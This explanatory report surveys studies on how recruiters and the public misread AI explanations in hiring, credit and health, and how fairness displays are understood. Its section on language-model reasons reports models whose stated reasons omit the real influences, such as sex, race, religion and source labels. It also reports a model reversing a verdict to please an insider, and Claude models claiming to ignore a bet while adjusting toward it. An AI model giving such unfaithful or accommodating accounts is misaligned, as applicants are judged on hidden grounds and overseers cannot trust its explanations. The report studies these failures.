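Each year of experience adds three points to Ben's score, so he needs two more years to make up the six points he is short of an interview. The chart that compares him with the average applicant has a bar of +9 for experience because he has eight years and the average is five, but the chart doesn't show that average. A recruiter could reasonably divide 9 by eight and conclude that each year is worth a little over one point, and that Ben needs more than five extra years.

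This is over-reading. The chart is faithful and the recruiter has read the bar correctly, but the chart doesn't show the value of a year, so the recruiter has assumed it. Nothing on the screen would reveal the mistake. If Ben asked for advice, the recruiter might confidently tell him that he had no realistic chance for years.

*Explanation Navigator* traced this kind of reasoning in interviews with nine people who looked at explanations of decisions on credit card limits. They generally understood what an explanation stated outright. When they wanted information it didn't contain, they often didn't notice it was missing, and reasoned from an assumption about how the explanation worked. For example, some people who saw a curve showing how one applicant's approval score would change as a single factor varied took features of the curve as evidence of the factor's importance.

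The paper calls such explanations "leaky" because they hide details that readers need to interpret them correctly. In Ben's chart, the hidden detail is the average applicant. Giving the interviewees more explanations through a dashboard or chatbot did not reliably correct misreadings they had already formed.

### Questions that an explanation cannot answer

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Can Users Correctly Interpret Machine Learning Explanations and Simultaneously Identify Their Limitations?*, measured whether people read more into a model's explanations than the explanations support. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom online, most without technical training, and showed them models that predicted a person's risk of a chronic disease from factors such as age, glucose and body mass index. About half the participants saw explanations of a weighted sum, and the rest saw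 explanations of a decision tree. Both kinds of model were simple enough for the researchers to check every explanation, so misleading explanations could not have caused wrong answers.

Each participant saw four types of explanation: an importance chart for the model as a whole, a what-if statement, the model's own equation or tree, and a decision-surface plot, a kind of map for one person. Ben's map could show experience along the bottom and gap length up the side, with one colour for an invitation and another for a rejection. The border would pass through a gap of seven months at eight years of experience and ten months at ten years, so a reader could see at once that the formula has no fixed limit on gaps.

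For every explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only the first. For an importance chart, the first statement might be that the model used all seven factors and that glucose mattered most. The right answer to the second was always "cannot infer". One such statement was that a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, which participants couldn't infer because the chart showed how much each factor counted but not in which direction.

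| Explanation | Correct when it gave the answer | Correct when it did not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-surface plot | 85% | about 24% | about 55% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% | about 44% |
| What-if statement | 53% | 39% | 46% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% | about 39% |

Xuan and colleagues report only the 39% in the third column, and the other figures in that column are estimates derived from their statistical model. People did significantly better on these questions with what-if statements than with any of the other three. People who looked at an importance chart were worse at recognizing what it left out than if they had guessed among the three options, which would give 33%.

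For the decision-surface plots, nobody could judge the statement that the two factors on the axes were the most influential of the seven. The researchers had chosen those two at random from the model's factors. A reader of Ben's plot could wrongly assume that experience and gaps mattered most, because the certificate would not appear at all. People also assumed that the factors in what-if statements were the most influential. With decision trees, they tended to pick the factor in the first question as the most important, as Bell and colleagues also found.

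Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 72 when the explanation settled the question and 67 when it didn't, although accuracy was far lower in the second case. When the explanation settled the question, people who were right were more confident than people who were wrong. When it didn't, people who drew an unsupported conclusion from importance charts or model structure were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell. There was no clear difference for the other two explanations.

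People rated the decision-surface plots easiest to understand, followed by importance charts, what-if statements and, well behind, model structure. These ratings matched how well people answered questions that could be answered from the explanation. The ratings did not indicate which explanations people would read too much into, since people found the importance chart easy but over-read it most. Participants who were best at reading the explanations were no better than others at noticing what was missing from them.

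### Health beliefs and the "cannot infer" answer

The medical setting probably made some of the unsupported conclusions more tempting. Many people have heard that a high BMI goes with diabetes, so they may have judged that statement from general knowledge without using the chart. They may even have been right about the model, since a conclusion the chart doesn't support can still be true. Similarly, a recruiter who assumes that more experience raises the score will usually be correct.

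People can misunderstand a model when it does something unexpected. In the experiment at Malt, Gemini marked freelancers down for low daily rates as well as high ones. A client who saw "daily rate" on a chart of important factors would probably assume that cheaper freelancers did better, and would have no reason to doubt it from the chart or from common sense.

The 39% figure for what-if statements may also make them look better than they are. A confused participant might choose "cannot infer", which would count as correct on the second kind of question. Participants got only 53% of the first kind right with what-if statements, so many of them were confused. Xuan and colleagues checked whether people used "cannot infer" as an easy way out, and found that the least confident participants chose it only slightly more often than average. But this compared different people, so it doesn't show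 whether the same person chose "cannot infer" more often when an explanation was harder to follow.

The participants were also members of the public thinking about a health app, and they did not have to decide on any applications. Recruiters have more practice judging candidates but also more opinions about what makes a good one, so it is hard to guess whether over-reading would be more or less common in hiring.

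### Which aid is safest

In both experiments, a fuller account of the model didn't help most readers. Showing HR managers the ranking criteria lowered their scores at every level of literacy, and participants in the health study gave the fewest correct answers when shown the model's own structure. The first aid was a description in words and the second was an equation or a tree, but both covered the whole model. This is a problem for employers who hope to meet a demand for transparency by publishing a page on "how our AI ranks candidates".

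Both studies also found that a display of important factors is easier to read than a what-if statement, but they seem to disagree about which is safer. Kalff and Simbeck's results suggest that an employer should show the important factors, which helped one group and did not significantly harm any. Xuan and colleagues' results favour what-if statements if the main worry is that people will read too much into an explanation, because charts of important factors led more people to conclusions that the chart didn't support.

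The disagreement may come from the questions. Kalff and Simbeck's single score combined statements that could be checked against the screen with statements that couldn't. Averaging Xuan and colleagues' two kinds of question in the same way gives 44% for importance charts and 46% for what-if statements, nearly a tie. A test would favour the charts if it had more questions of the first kind, and the what-if statements if it had more of the second. The aids also differed. Kalff and Simbeck's version named the factors without showing their strength, so managers had no bar lengths to calculate from.

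Decision-surface plots did best overall in the health study, mainly because people read them so well. Neither experiment tested them on HR managers, and they can show only two factors at a time. They would suit a short formula like Ben's, but for a model with hundreds of factors, like the one for child welfare, someone would have to choose which two to plot, and readers would probably assume those two were important.

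No aid is safe for every question, so the sensible choice depends on how the recruiter will use it. A list of factors is enough for checking whether the model uses something it shouldn't. A what-if statement is better for advising Ben, since it gives the two years directly and leaves no arithmetic to get wrong. A recruiter who finds either display clear could still be mistaken about what it leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes choosing pairs of explanations that fill each other's gaps. A later section covers this and other remedies.

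## Reasons written by language models

Software calculates factor-importance charts and what-if statements from the model, so the main danger is that people misread them. When a language model does the screening, the same model usually writes the recruiter a short explanation, such as "Ben has solid experience, but his ten-month employment gap raises concerns." Recruiters can read that sentence without training, but it is much harder to find out whether the gap affected the verdict.

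### Plausible and faithful reasons

A language model writes a reason the same way it writes a verdict, by adding one word at a time to the text so far. The program keeps no separate record of what influenced the verdict that the reason could copy. If the verdict comes first, the reason is text that is likely to follow a CV and the word "reject". If the model reasons step by step before it decides, the written steps can influence the verdict, but so can details of the CV that the steps leave out.

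*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people or resembles human reasoning, whether or not it is faithful. The sentence about Ben's gap is plausible because many recruiters would have written it, but it is faithful only if the gap lowered his chances. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, since a faithful account of why Amazon's models favoured the verb "executed" would have sounded absurd.

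Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that reasons written by language models tend to be highly plausible, partly because developers train the models to write coherent and helpful text, and partly because the models tend to agree with their users. A reason's plausibility is therefore weak evidence that it is true. Roy and colleagues give an example of how easily a model's reasons can change with its verdict. When a user inside the company asked for a rejected candidate to be shortlisted, the model changed its verdict, changed its finding on the required qualifications from "not met" to "met", and wrote new explanations, although the CV was the same.

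Researchers can estimate how often a model's stated reason is the real one by fitting a formula like Ben's to the model's choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and efficacy, and the models had to name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni estimated a weight for each attribute from the choices in 400 problems, then tested the weights on 100 new problems.

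The weighted formula predicted the models' choices about 80% of the time. The models named the attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice as their main reason only 61% of the time. This rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini on policies. Some of the mismatches are probably due to errors in the formula, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so their reasons were far from random. But a recruiter who took the stated main reason as fact would often be wrong.

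*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that how faithfully a model explained its own answers depended heavily on the model and the task. A good result for one screening product is therefore little help in judging another.

### Finding what the reasons leave out

A recruiter who reads one CV and one reason cannot see what the reason omits. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, developed an automatic way to look for omissions across many applications:

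1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's sex or fluency in Spanish. It does not see the screening model's answers.
2. For each factor, the software edits the applications in two ways, once to add or strengthen the factor and once to remove it. A quality check discards factors whose edits also change something else, which happened to 42% of them.
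3. The screening model judges both versions, and the software counts the pairs in which the decision flips. If the factor has no effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common.
4. For the flipped pairs, another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the factor as a ground for the decision. Merely repeating that the applicant speaks Spanish does not count, but dismissing it as irrelevant does. If the reasoning cites the factor in more than 30% of the flipped pairs, the software treats the factor as mentioned and drops it.

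Suppose the screening model judges 1,000 CVs with and without fluent Spanish. It invites 60 applicants only when their CV includes Spanish and 20 only when it doesn't. The effect is (60 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 4 percentage points. If Spanish made no difference, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The method reports Spanish as an "unmentioned" factor, meaning one seldom or never mentioned, if the model cites it in its reasoning for 24 or fewer of the 80 flipped pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues say the threshold makes little difference, because models tend to cite a factor either often or hardly ever.

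The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 applications for a software engineering job, and also on loan and university admissions decisions. In hiring, factors that the models did not mention in their reasons changed the rate of invitations by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Nearly all of these factors concerned sex or ethnicity, and they favored women and people with Black-sounding names. The exception was knowledge of Spanish, which one model, QwQ-32B, favored although the job description did not ask for any particular spoken language.

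In the clearest example, from the loan test, two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its reason for the refusal was that the applicant's debts were too large for their income, and its reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Both reasons are plausible, and a loan officer would see only one of them. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points, but the model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

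The models' reasoning did mention many other factors, including how near the applicant lived and whether they had worked abroad. The other six models' reasoning cited Spanish. In the loan test, the software dropped 97% of the factors it had proposed for QwQ-32B because the model's reasoning cited them. The software drops many of these factors before measuring whether they change any decisions, so 97% is not the share of the model's real influences that appeared in its reasoning.

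A model can also mention a factor without acknowledging that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic factors far more than the other models. In the university test it sometimes counted them in an applicant's favour, but in the loan test it called them irrelevant. The method counts both as mentions, even if the claim of irrelevance is false.

The method seems fairly reliable. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain applicants without saying so, the software detected 85% of the hidden preferences. It agreed with human readers 84% of the time on what counts as a citation. Most of its errors involved counting a citation where people saw none, so it may miss some omissions. It also can't find a factor that no person or machine proposes testing. All seven models date from 2025.

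### Silence about sex and race

The CVs in that test came from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), in which Karvonen and Marks had looked for the same omissions by hand. The models they tested treated men and women, and Black and White candidates, almost equally when the prompt was simple. Adding realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, although every prompt told the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks then used keywords and a second language model to search the written justifications for mentions of race or sex, and found none.

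The most detailed analysis was of Claude 4 Sonnet, which invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 CVs, its decision changed when only the signals of race or sex changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged those signals. Some of these decisions may have changed by chance, since language models can give different answers to the same question, and in those cases the reasoning had nothing to acknowledge. But chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of 10 points.

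Removing names would not have solved the problem. In another test, the CVs were anonymous but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can also suggest other things, such as prestige, but the difference mostly disappeared when the researchers neutralised the part of the models' internal calculations associated with race. This is good evidence that race was the main cause. A justification that praised the candidate's "active professional network" would still have looked proper.

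Karvonen and Marks think that the reasons a model writes are especially likely to differ from the real basis for its decision in screening. A model may need to write out the steps of a hard mathematical problem to solve it, so the steps are likely to contain the real basis for the answer. It can judge a CV without writing out its reasoning, and almost any CV contains enough strengths and weaknesses to justify either decision.

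### Tests on newer models

Researchers used to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model admitted using it, but such tests are less useful now because recent models often ignore the hint. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses tests built around things that models seem to favour without any hint.

In one test, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet with a friend. The bet will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. A model that ignored the bet would favor the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 favored it 58% of the time. Gemini often acknowledged in its reasoning that it was adjusting the estimate. Claude models often wrote that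 they were ignoring the bet while revising the number until it favored the good cause.

In another of their tests, which is closer to screening, software agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had to pick the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but labels in the file credited them at random to four different models. Both agents more often chose answers credited to the more capable models. In 500 runs each, neither agent mentioned the labels in the text it wrote for the user. The preference disappeared when the agents were instructed to load only the questions and answers, so withholding the labels worked better than relying on the agents to disclose that they had used them.

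These tests suggest that written reasons still omit influences on a model's answers. However, Betley and colleagues chose the tasks to elicit such influences, and none of the tasks involved job applicants.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, give the best evidence on the other side. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, descriptions of people from real datasets. One task was to predict whether an employee would soon leave the company. Five other language models then guessed what the first model would answer about a person who differed in one or two respects, first without its reason and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reason delivered:

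**Gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)**

If the guesses were right 80% of the time without the reason and 85% with it, the gain would be 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. A model's own reasons also helped more than reasons other models wrote for the same answer, even when those models were stronger. The reasons therefore seem to contain some information about the model that an outsider could not have supplied.

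Between 5% and 15% of the reasons were highly misleading, meaning that all five guessers got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should swerve. It let four men die instead of four women and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason, but it intervened when the researchers swapped the sexes. Such cases were not typical. In an income-prediction task, reasons were more likely to mislead when the person's education or occupation changed than when their sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most misleading reasons came from the difficulty of describing complicated criteria, with little sign that models were hiding prejudice.

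Mayne and colleagues' results are compatible with those on hiring. A recruiter can learn from a reason that the model favors experience, which affects many decisions, without learning that it also uses sex, which affects three to five in a hundred. Leaving out sex would barely change how well anyone could predict the model's decisions overall, but an employer with 10,000 applicants would still be treating several hundred of them differently because of their sex.

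The hiring tests also changed a candidate's sex and nothing else, but in real applications sex often goes with other differences, such as an employment gap like Ben's. *LIBERTy* (2026) provides constructed CVs in which sex affects the candidate's rating only through education, work experience and similar factors. The researchers specified these links, so others can compare a model's explanations with known effects.

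### Whether asking for a reason changes the decision

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model decides more carefully when it has to explain its decisions, as an employer might hope. The study used 18 models and 4,100 constructed CVs for jobs in Singapore. The CVs had no names, but most listed languages, hobbies and volunteering that suggested one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes. The models either compared two CVs or scored each one separately. In half the tests, they first wrote a two- or three-sentence explanation.

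Tan and colleagues measured the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of the eight groups. When the models compared CVs, the average gap in how often a group won was 6.5 percentage points without an explanation and 7.2 with one. When they scored CVs separately, the gap in how often a group received the top score for a job was 6.3 points without an explanation and 7.2 with one. Some models improved with explanations and others got worse, and none of the tests for an overall direction was statistically significant. The results are therefore better evidence that explanations do not reliably reduce bias than that asking for them "may amplify bias", as the researchers say.

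Karvonen and Marks found a larger effect, but it changed with the prompt. With one company's description in the prompt, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The difference disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Asking a screening model to write reasons for its decisions can change which applicants pass. An employer that tests a model without written reasons and later adds them to help recruiters would need to test it again.

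### What readers do with the reasons

A recruiter may have information about a candidate that the model lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading the model's reasoning. The study recruited 752 people online to act as hiring managers. About 60% of them had some hiring experience.

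Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula weighted these 1, 1.2 and 1.5 to determine who was worth hiring, so fit counted most. The participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, saw ten past decisions to learn the pattern from. In the first 20 rounds, neither knew the candidates' fit. In the next 20, the participants knew it, and the researchers told them that the AI did not. In every round, participants made their own decision first, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

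One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw a longer version with three lines of argument.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, fit unknown | Agreed with the AI, fit known | Gain in accuracy from knowing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

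Everyone did better once they knew the candidates' fit, but people who saw the AI's reasoning improved less. They agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than the others did, although they knew it lacked the most important fact. The length of the reasoning made no clear difference to agreement, so shortening it to one paragraph would not solve the problem.

In the first 20 rounds, the extra agreement helped because the AI did better than people who did not know the candidates' fit. Chen and colleagues report that those who saw its reasoning became modestly more accurate. Showing the reasoning may therefore help a recruiter who knows only the CV. This early improvement also complicates the main result. The last column compares each group's accuracy in the two halves of the experiment, so a group that did better in the first half had less room to improve, which may explain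 part of the smaller gain. The agreement figures are stronger evidence, because reasoning raised agreement by only one or two points when people had no extra knowledge and by four when they did.

The reasoning shown to readers was also more persuasive than the AI's original reasoning. Chen and colleagues describe the original as naturally containing doubts and inconsistencies, and as not designed to persuade, but they had a language model rewrite it before displaying it. For the long version, they asked for three reasons supporting the final decision, written as if the decision had not yet been made. For the short version, they ruled out phrases such as "difficult to decide". Readers therefore saw a confident argument for a decision already made, similar to what many products display. They might have relied less on a text that kept the doubts.

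A recruiter's extra knowledge may also be less useful in a real company than in the experiment, where fit was the best predictor because the researchers made it so. A recruiter who knows a good reason for Ben's gap has grounds to overrule the model, but one who merely liked him in a short conversation might do better to follow it.

### Asking follow-up questions

A recruiter who doubts a written reason can ask the model to explain further. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation helps people understand a model that predicts who is creditworthy. Each of 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with the model's advice, which was right 70% of the time.

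A control group got the advice without explanations. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including factor importance, what-if statements and a display for trying out changes. Two more groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, and one group's chat also referred to the factors that participants had said mattered to them. The last group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose a suitable explanation and put it into words.

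| Help with the advice | Kept a correct first answer when the model was wrong | Final accuracy | Average minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Scripted chat using the person's own criteria | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Language model chat | 11% | 63% | 62 |

People who could question the language model spent almost three times as long as the control group and were no more accurate. They nearly always abandoned a correct initial answer when the model disagreed. All the groups with explanations also adopted more of the model's good advice, although the increase was statistically clear only for the first scripted chat. The good advice they adopted offset the correct answers they abandoned, so final accuracy hardly differed. That offers little reassurance to an employer that keeps a recruiter in the process to catch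 the model's mistakes.

The 11% is less precise than it looks because the model was wrong on only three of the ten applications, which gave each person at most three chances to resist its errors. He and colleagues also added the language model group after registering their plan for the rest of the experiment.

He and colleagues report that this group understood the model's factors significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. They compared the three factors that people said had influenced their own decision with the factors that mattered most to the model, so a person who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly. Such disagreement is unlikely to explain the whole result, since people in this group followed the model's advice as often as anyone else. They may have accepted its advice without understanding its criteria. The researchers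 suspect that conversation strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth, but unlike Chromik and colleagues, they did not test this by asking people to explain the model.

The GPT-4 assistant at least had reliable explanations to work from, because separate software had calculated them. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour using language models this way, to put accurate but technical explanations into ordinary words. They warn that the models can still leave things out or invent causes, and recommend checking the text against the original explanation.

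When a recruiter asks a screening model why it rejected Ben, the model writes an answer to suit the conversation, with no such calculation behind it. If the recruiter sounds doubtful, the model may change its verdict and give new reasons, as it did for Roy and colleagues' user. The recruiter would learn more by starting a new session and submitting Ben's CV several times with the gap and several times without it. If the verdicts are the same either way, the gap was probably not the reason, even if it sounded sensible.

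## Displays of who passes and who is rejected

An employer can find out how a model treats applicants in general by counting who passes and who is rejected. Submitting one applicant's CV several times shows only how the model treats that applicant. Counting requires no access to the model, so it works equally well for a three-factor formula and a language model.

Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 40 of the men and 20 of the women pass. Their selection rates are 40% and 20%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by the rate of the group that does best:

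**Impact ratio for women = 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.5**

In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, uses a threshold of 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. As Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, explain, a ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact only if the difference is also statistically significant. The usual test divides the difference in rates by the amount of variation expected by chance:

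**z = (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ √[0.30 × 0.70 × (1/100 + 1/100)] = 3.1**

The 0.30 is the share of all applicants who passed. A z of at least 1.96 is significant, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference here. If only ten men and ten women had applied, and four men and two women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.5 but z would be 1.0. A display that prints only the ratio makes the two cases look the same.

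The ratio of pass rates can also make a large difference look small. If 90% of men and 75% of women pass, the ratio is 0.83, which is not flagged, although the model rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

### What a ratio of 0.5 leaves open

The ratio shows a pattern but not its cause. The model might use sex directly, it might penalise employment gaps that are longer among women, or the advertisement might have attracted stronger male applicants than female ones. Bommasani and colleagues note that adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not necessarily mean the employer broke the law.

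The ratio also doesn't show whether the best people passed. Suppose the employer knew which applicants could do the job. The table shows two possibilities for the women, both with a ratio of 0.5.

| | Men | Women, case A | Women, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Could do the job | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Could do the job and passed | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Could not do the job but passed | 4 | 2 | 2 |
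| Share of capable people rejected | 28% | 28% | 64% |

The model rejects capable men and women at the same rate in case A, but in case B it rejects capable women more than twice as often as capable men. Equal selection rates would also prove little, because the employer could achieve them by passing 20 more women chosen at random.

Only error rates can distinguish case A from case B, and calculating them requires knowing how the rejected people would have done, which employers rarely know. Error rates are easier to calculate when the outcome becomes known for people on both sides of the cutoff, such as in predicting whether defendants released on bail will reoffend.

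### Tables of right and wrong predictions

The standard display of a model's errors is a table of four counts, called a confusion matrix. For a screening model, it shows how many capable people passed and how many were rejected, and the same for people who could not do the job. Technical versions label these counts "true positive", "false negative" and so on. *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 102 people, in which 98% had trouble with the terms and 54% were unsure in which direction to read the table.

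The same count can produce two different percentages, depending on which group it is divided by. In case B, the model rejected 32 of the 50 capable women, or 64%. It rejected 80 women in total, so 40% of the women it rejected were capable. Someone could quote either figure as "the error rate for women".

Shen and colleagues then showed 483 people one of five displays of how well a model had predicted reoffending in two groups of defendants. One was the standard table. The other four replaced the technical terms with plain labels, such as "labeled high risk" and "reoffended", and three of them also replaced the table with a diagram. Participants answered 11 questions and rated how easy the display was to understand.

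| Display | Correct answers out of 11 | Rated easy to understand (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard table | 6.65 | 2.91 |
| Table with plain labels | 8.18 | 5.12 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.20 | 5.05 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.57 | 4.94 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 | 4.76 |

Plain labels clearly improved the answers and the ratings, and they take almost no effort to add. Among the diagrams, only the flow chart led to significantly better answers overall than the relabelled table, and that result probably would not remain significant after a strict correction for the three comparisons. People did not find the flow chart any easier, perhaps because it was unfamiliar.

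The labels mainly helped people find numbers in the table and predict what would happen to a new defendant. On the four questions that involved comparing the groups or working out percentages, the average score rose only from 2.63 to 2.86, which could be chance. An employer needs those skills to find out whether its tool makes more mistakes about women.

*Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people understood fairness rules in a hiring scenario. In the main study, 349 people each learned one of four rules, with pictures of coloured figures in two boxes, one for applicants who got offers and one for those who did not. The average score was 53%. People who learned the rule requiring equal selection rates understood their rule best. Scores were 11 percentage points lower among those whose rule required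 the employer to reject equal shares of qualified men and qualified women. Several participants did not see why an employer would reject qualified people at all.

That harder rule is the one that separates case A from case B. However, its scores are not strictly comparable with those for equal selection rates, because the researchers dropped questions that did not measure understanding reliably, leaving four for the harder rule and seven for equal selection rates. People's confidence that they could apply their rule was unrelated to their scores. In a smaller first study, which covered only equal selection rates, more confident people did better.

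### Passed and rejected people side by side

An employer can also display individual applicants side by side. Beside Ben, who scored 54, the screen might show someone with the same experience and certificate but a seven-month gap, who scored 60 and got an interview. This pair shows the effect of the gap clearly, but real pairs seldom differ in only one respect. An applicant with twelve years of experience, an eight-month gap and no certificate also scores 60. A recruiter who compared that person with Ben might conclude that the model ignores certificates, although a certificate is worth ten points. Whoever chooses the pairs can therefore influence what the recruiter learns.

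A chart of everyone's scores avoids this problem, but its design can affect what readers think of the people in it. Holder and Xiong (2022), in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, ran four online experiments with charts of inequality between groups. In the first, 329 people saw the wages of four groups of restaurant staff, shown either as a bar for each group's average or as a dot for each person with the average marked. They then rated explanations for the wage differences from 0 to 100. Some explanations were personal, such as one group working harder than another, and others were external, such as one group working in more expensive restaurants. The charts contained no evidence for either kind.

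People agreed more with the external explanations, but on average 38% agreed with the personal ones. Agreement with the personal explanations was about seven points higher among those who saw bars. Two other experiments found more agreement when the chart hid how much individuals within a group differed. In one of them, short error bars showing the uncertainty in each group's average led to about five points more agreement than long error bars showing the spread of individuals.

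These differences are small, and none of the charts concerned hiring. But a recruiter who sees "men 40%, women 20%" could easily make the same mistake and conclude that the women were weaker candidates. A chart with a dot for each applicant's score would at least show that 20 women scored higher than 60 of the men.

### A dashboard for finding bias

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without technical training can use such figures to find a disadvantaged group. With help from HR specialists, they built FairAware, a dashboard that displays the results of a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers rather than screening their CVs. A group that this system treats badly hears about fewer jobs, which is a different harm from having more applications rejected.

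FairAware shows four measures for each group:

- **Group balance** compares the group's rate of suggestions with the average rate. In the example of 100 men and 100 women, the average is 30%, so women are at −10 percentage points.
- **Impact ratio** is the measure described above.
- **Consistency** is the share of the most similar candidates who got the same result, averaged over the group.
- **What-if fairness** is the share of people whose result would change if their sex, or another sensitive characteristic, were different. For Ben's formula, changing only sex would give zero.

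The dashboard also combines the four into an overall fairness score, using weights that the user can change. During the design interviews, one person tried to interpret a score of 77% as 77 people in 100 being treated fairly. Two of the five interviewees found the 80% rule confusing, so the team removed it from the explanation and used colours to indicate a low ratio. This is simpler, but a user who sees red can't tell what the threshold is or who set it.

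The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built disadvantages into the data, so they knew which groups should do worst. Women, for example, had two fewer skills on average. The system matched people to vacancies by their skills, so the women's disadvantage came from their records, not from a rule about sex. An impact ratio would be equally low if such a rule had caused the disadvantage.

The participants were 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers, recruited online. They followed a tutorial, took a test, used the dashboard for about 17 minutes, and took the test again. The two groups did about equally well throughout.

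In the first task, participants chose a characteristic and named the group with the worst results. Of the 70 participants, 42 answered correctly, 14 answered incorrectly, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". This is a fairly good result for a first session, but participants could read the answer off the screen without knowing what the measures meant.

The test results suggest that many did so. The median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, a gain of less than half a mark out of 12.5. The gain was statistically significant overall, but not for the HR employees alone. Nobody took the test twice without using the dashboard in between, so some of the gain may come from practice. The test was hard, and 72% of the marks involved the overall fairness score, which is specific to FairAware, so a person could understand impact ratios well and still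 score low.

Many participants did not understand impact ratios well. Before the tasks, 40 participants picked the correct meaning from a list, but 16 of them scored zero when the next question asked them to explain it in their own words, even though the list was still visible. Some may not have bothered to write a proper answer. But the measure is easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues themselves write that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their own definition a low one does.

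How well people felt they understood the dashboard was much more closely related to their familiarity with fairness measures and graphs than to their test scores. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the correlations were 0.51 for fairness measures, 0.44 for graphs and 0.26 for test scores. Familiarity with fairness measures had a correlation of only 0.20 with test scores. The illusion of explanatory depth may be part of the reason.

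Neither test scores nor perceived understanding predicted which participants found the worst-off group. Verheyden and colleagues call time spent on the task the only significant predictor, although they also report that the successful participants were younger. Extra time may have helped people, or careful people may have taken longer and answered better. Participants chose their own pace, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

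The last task was to investigate what else might have influenced the bias. FairAware had a page for this, called a causal graph, but its lines showed only how strongly characteristics were associated. Ten of the 70 participants used it for the task. Seven called it the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of those seven had used it for its intended purpose.

### When the average looks clean

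An impact ratio that covers too many jobs at once can mislead even someone who understands it perfectly. Bommasani and colleagues studied the recommendations of pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants by how they play online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database, so the model selects people who play like the existing staff. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

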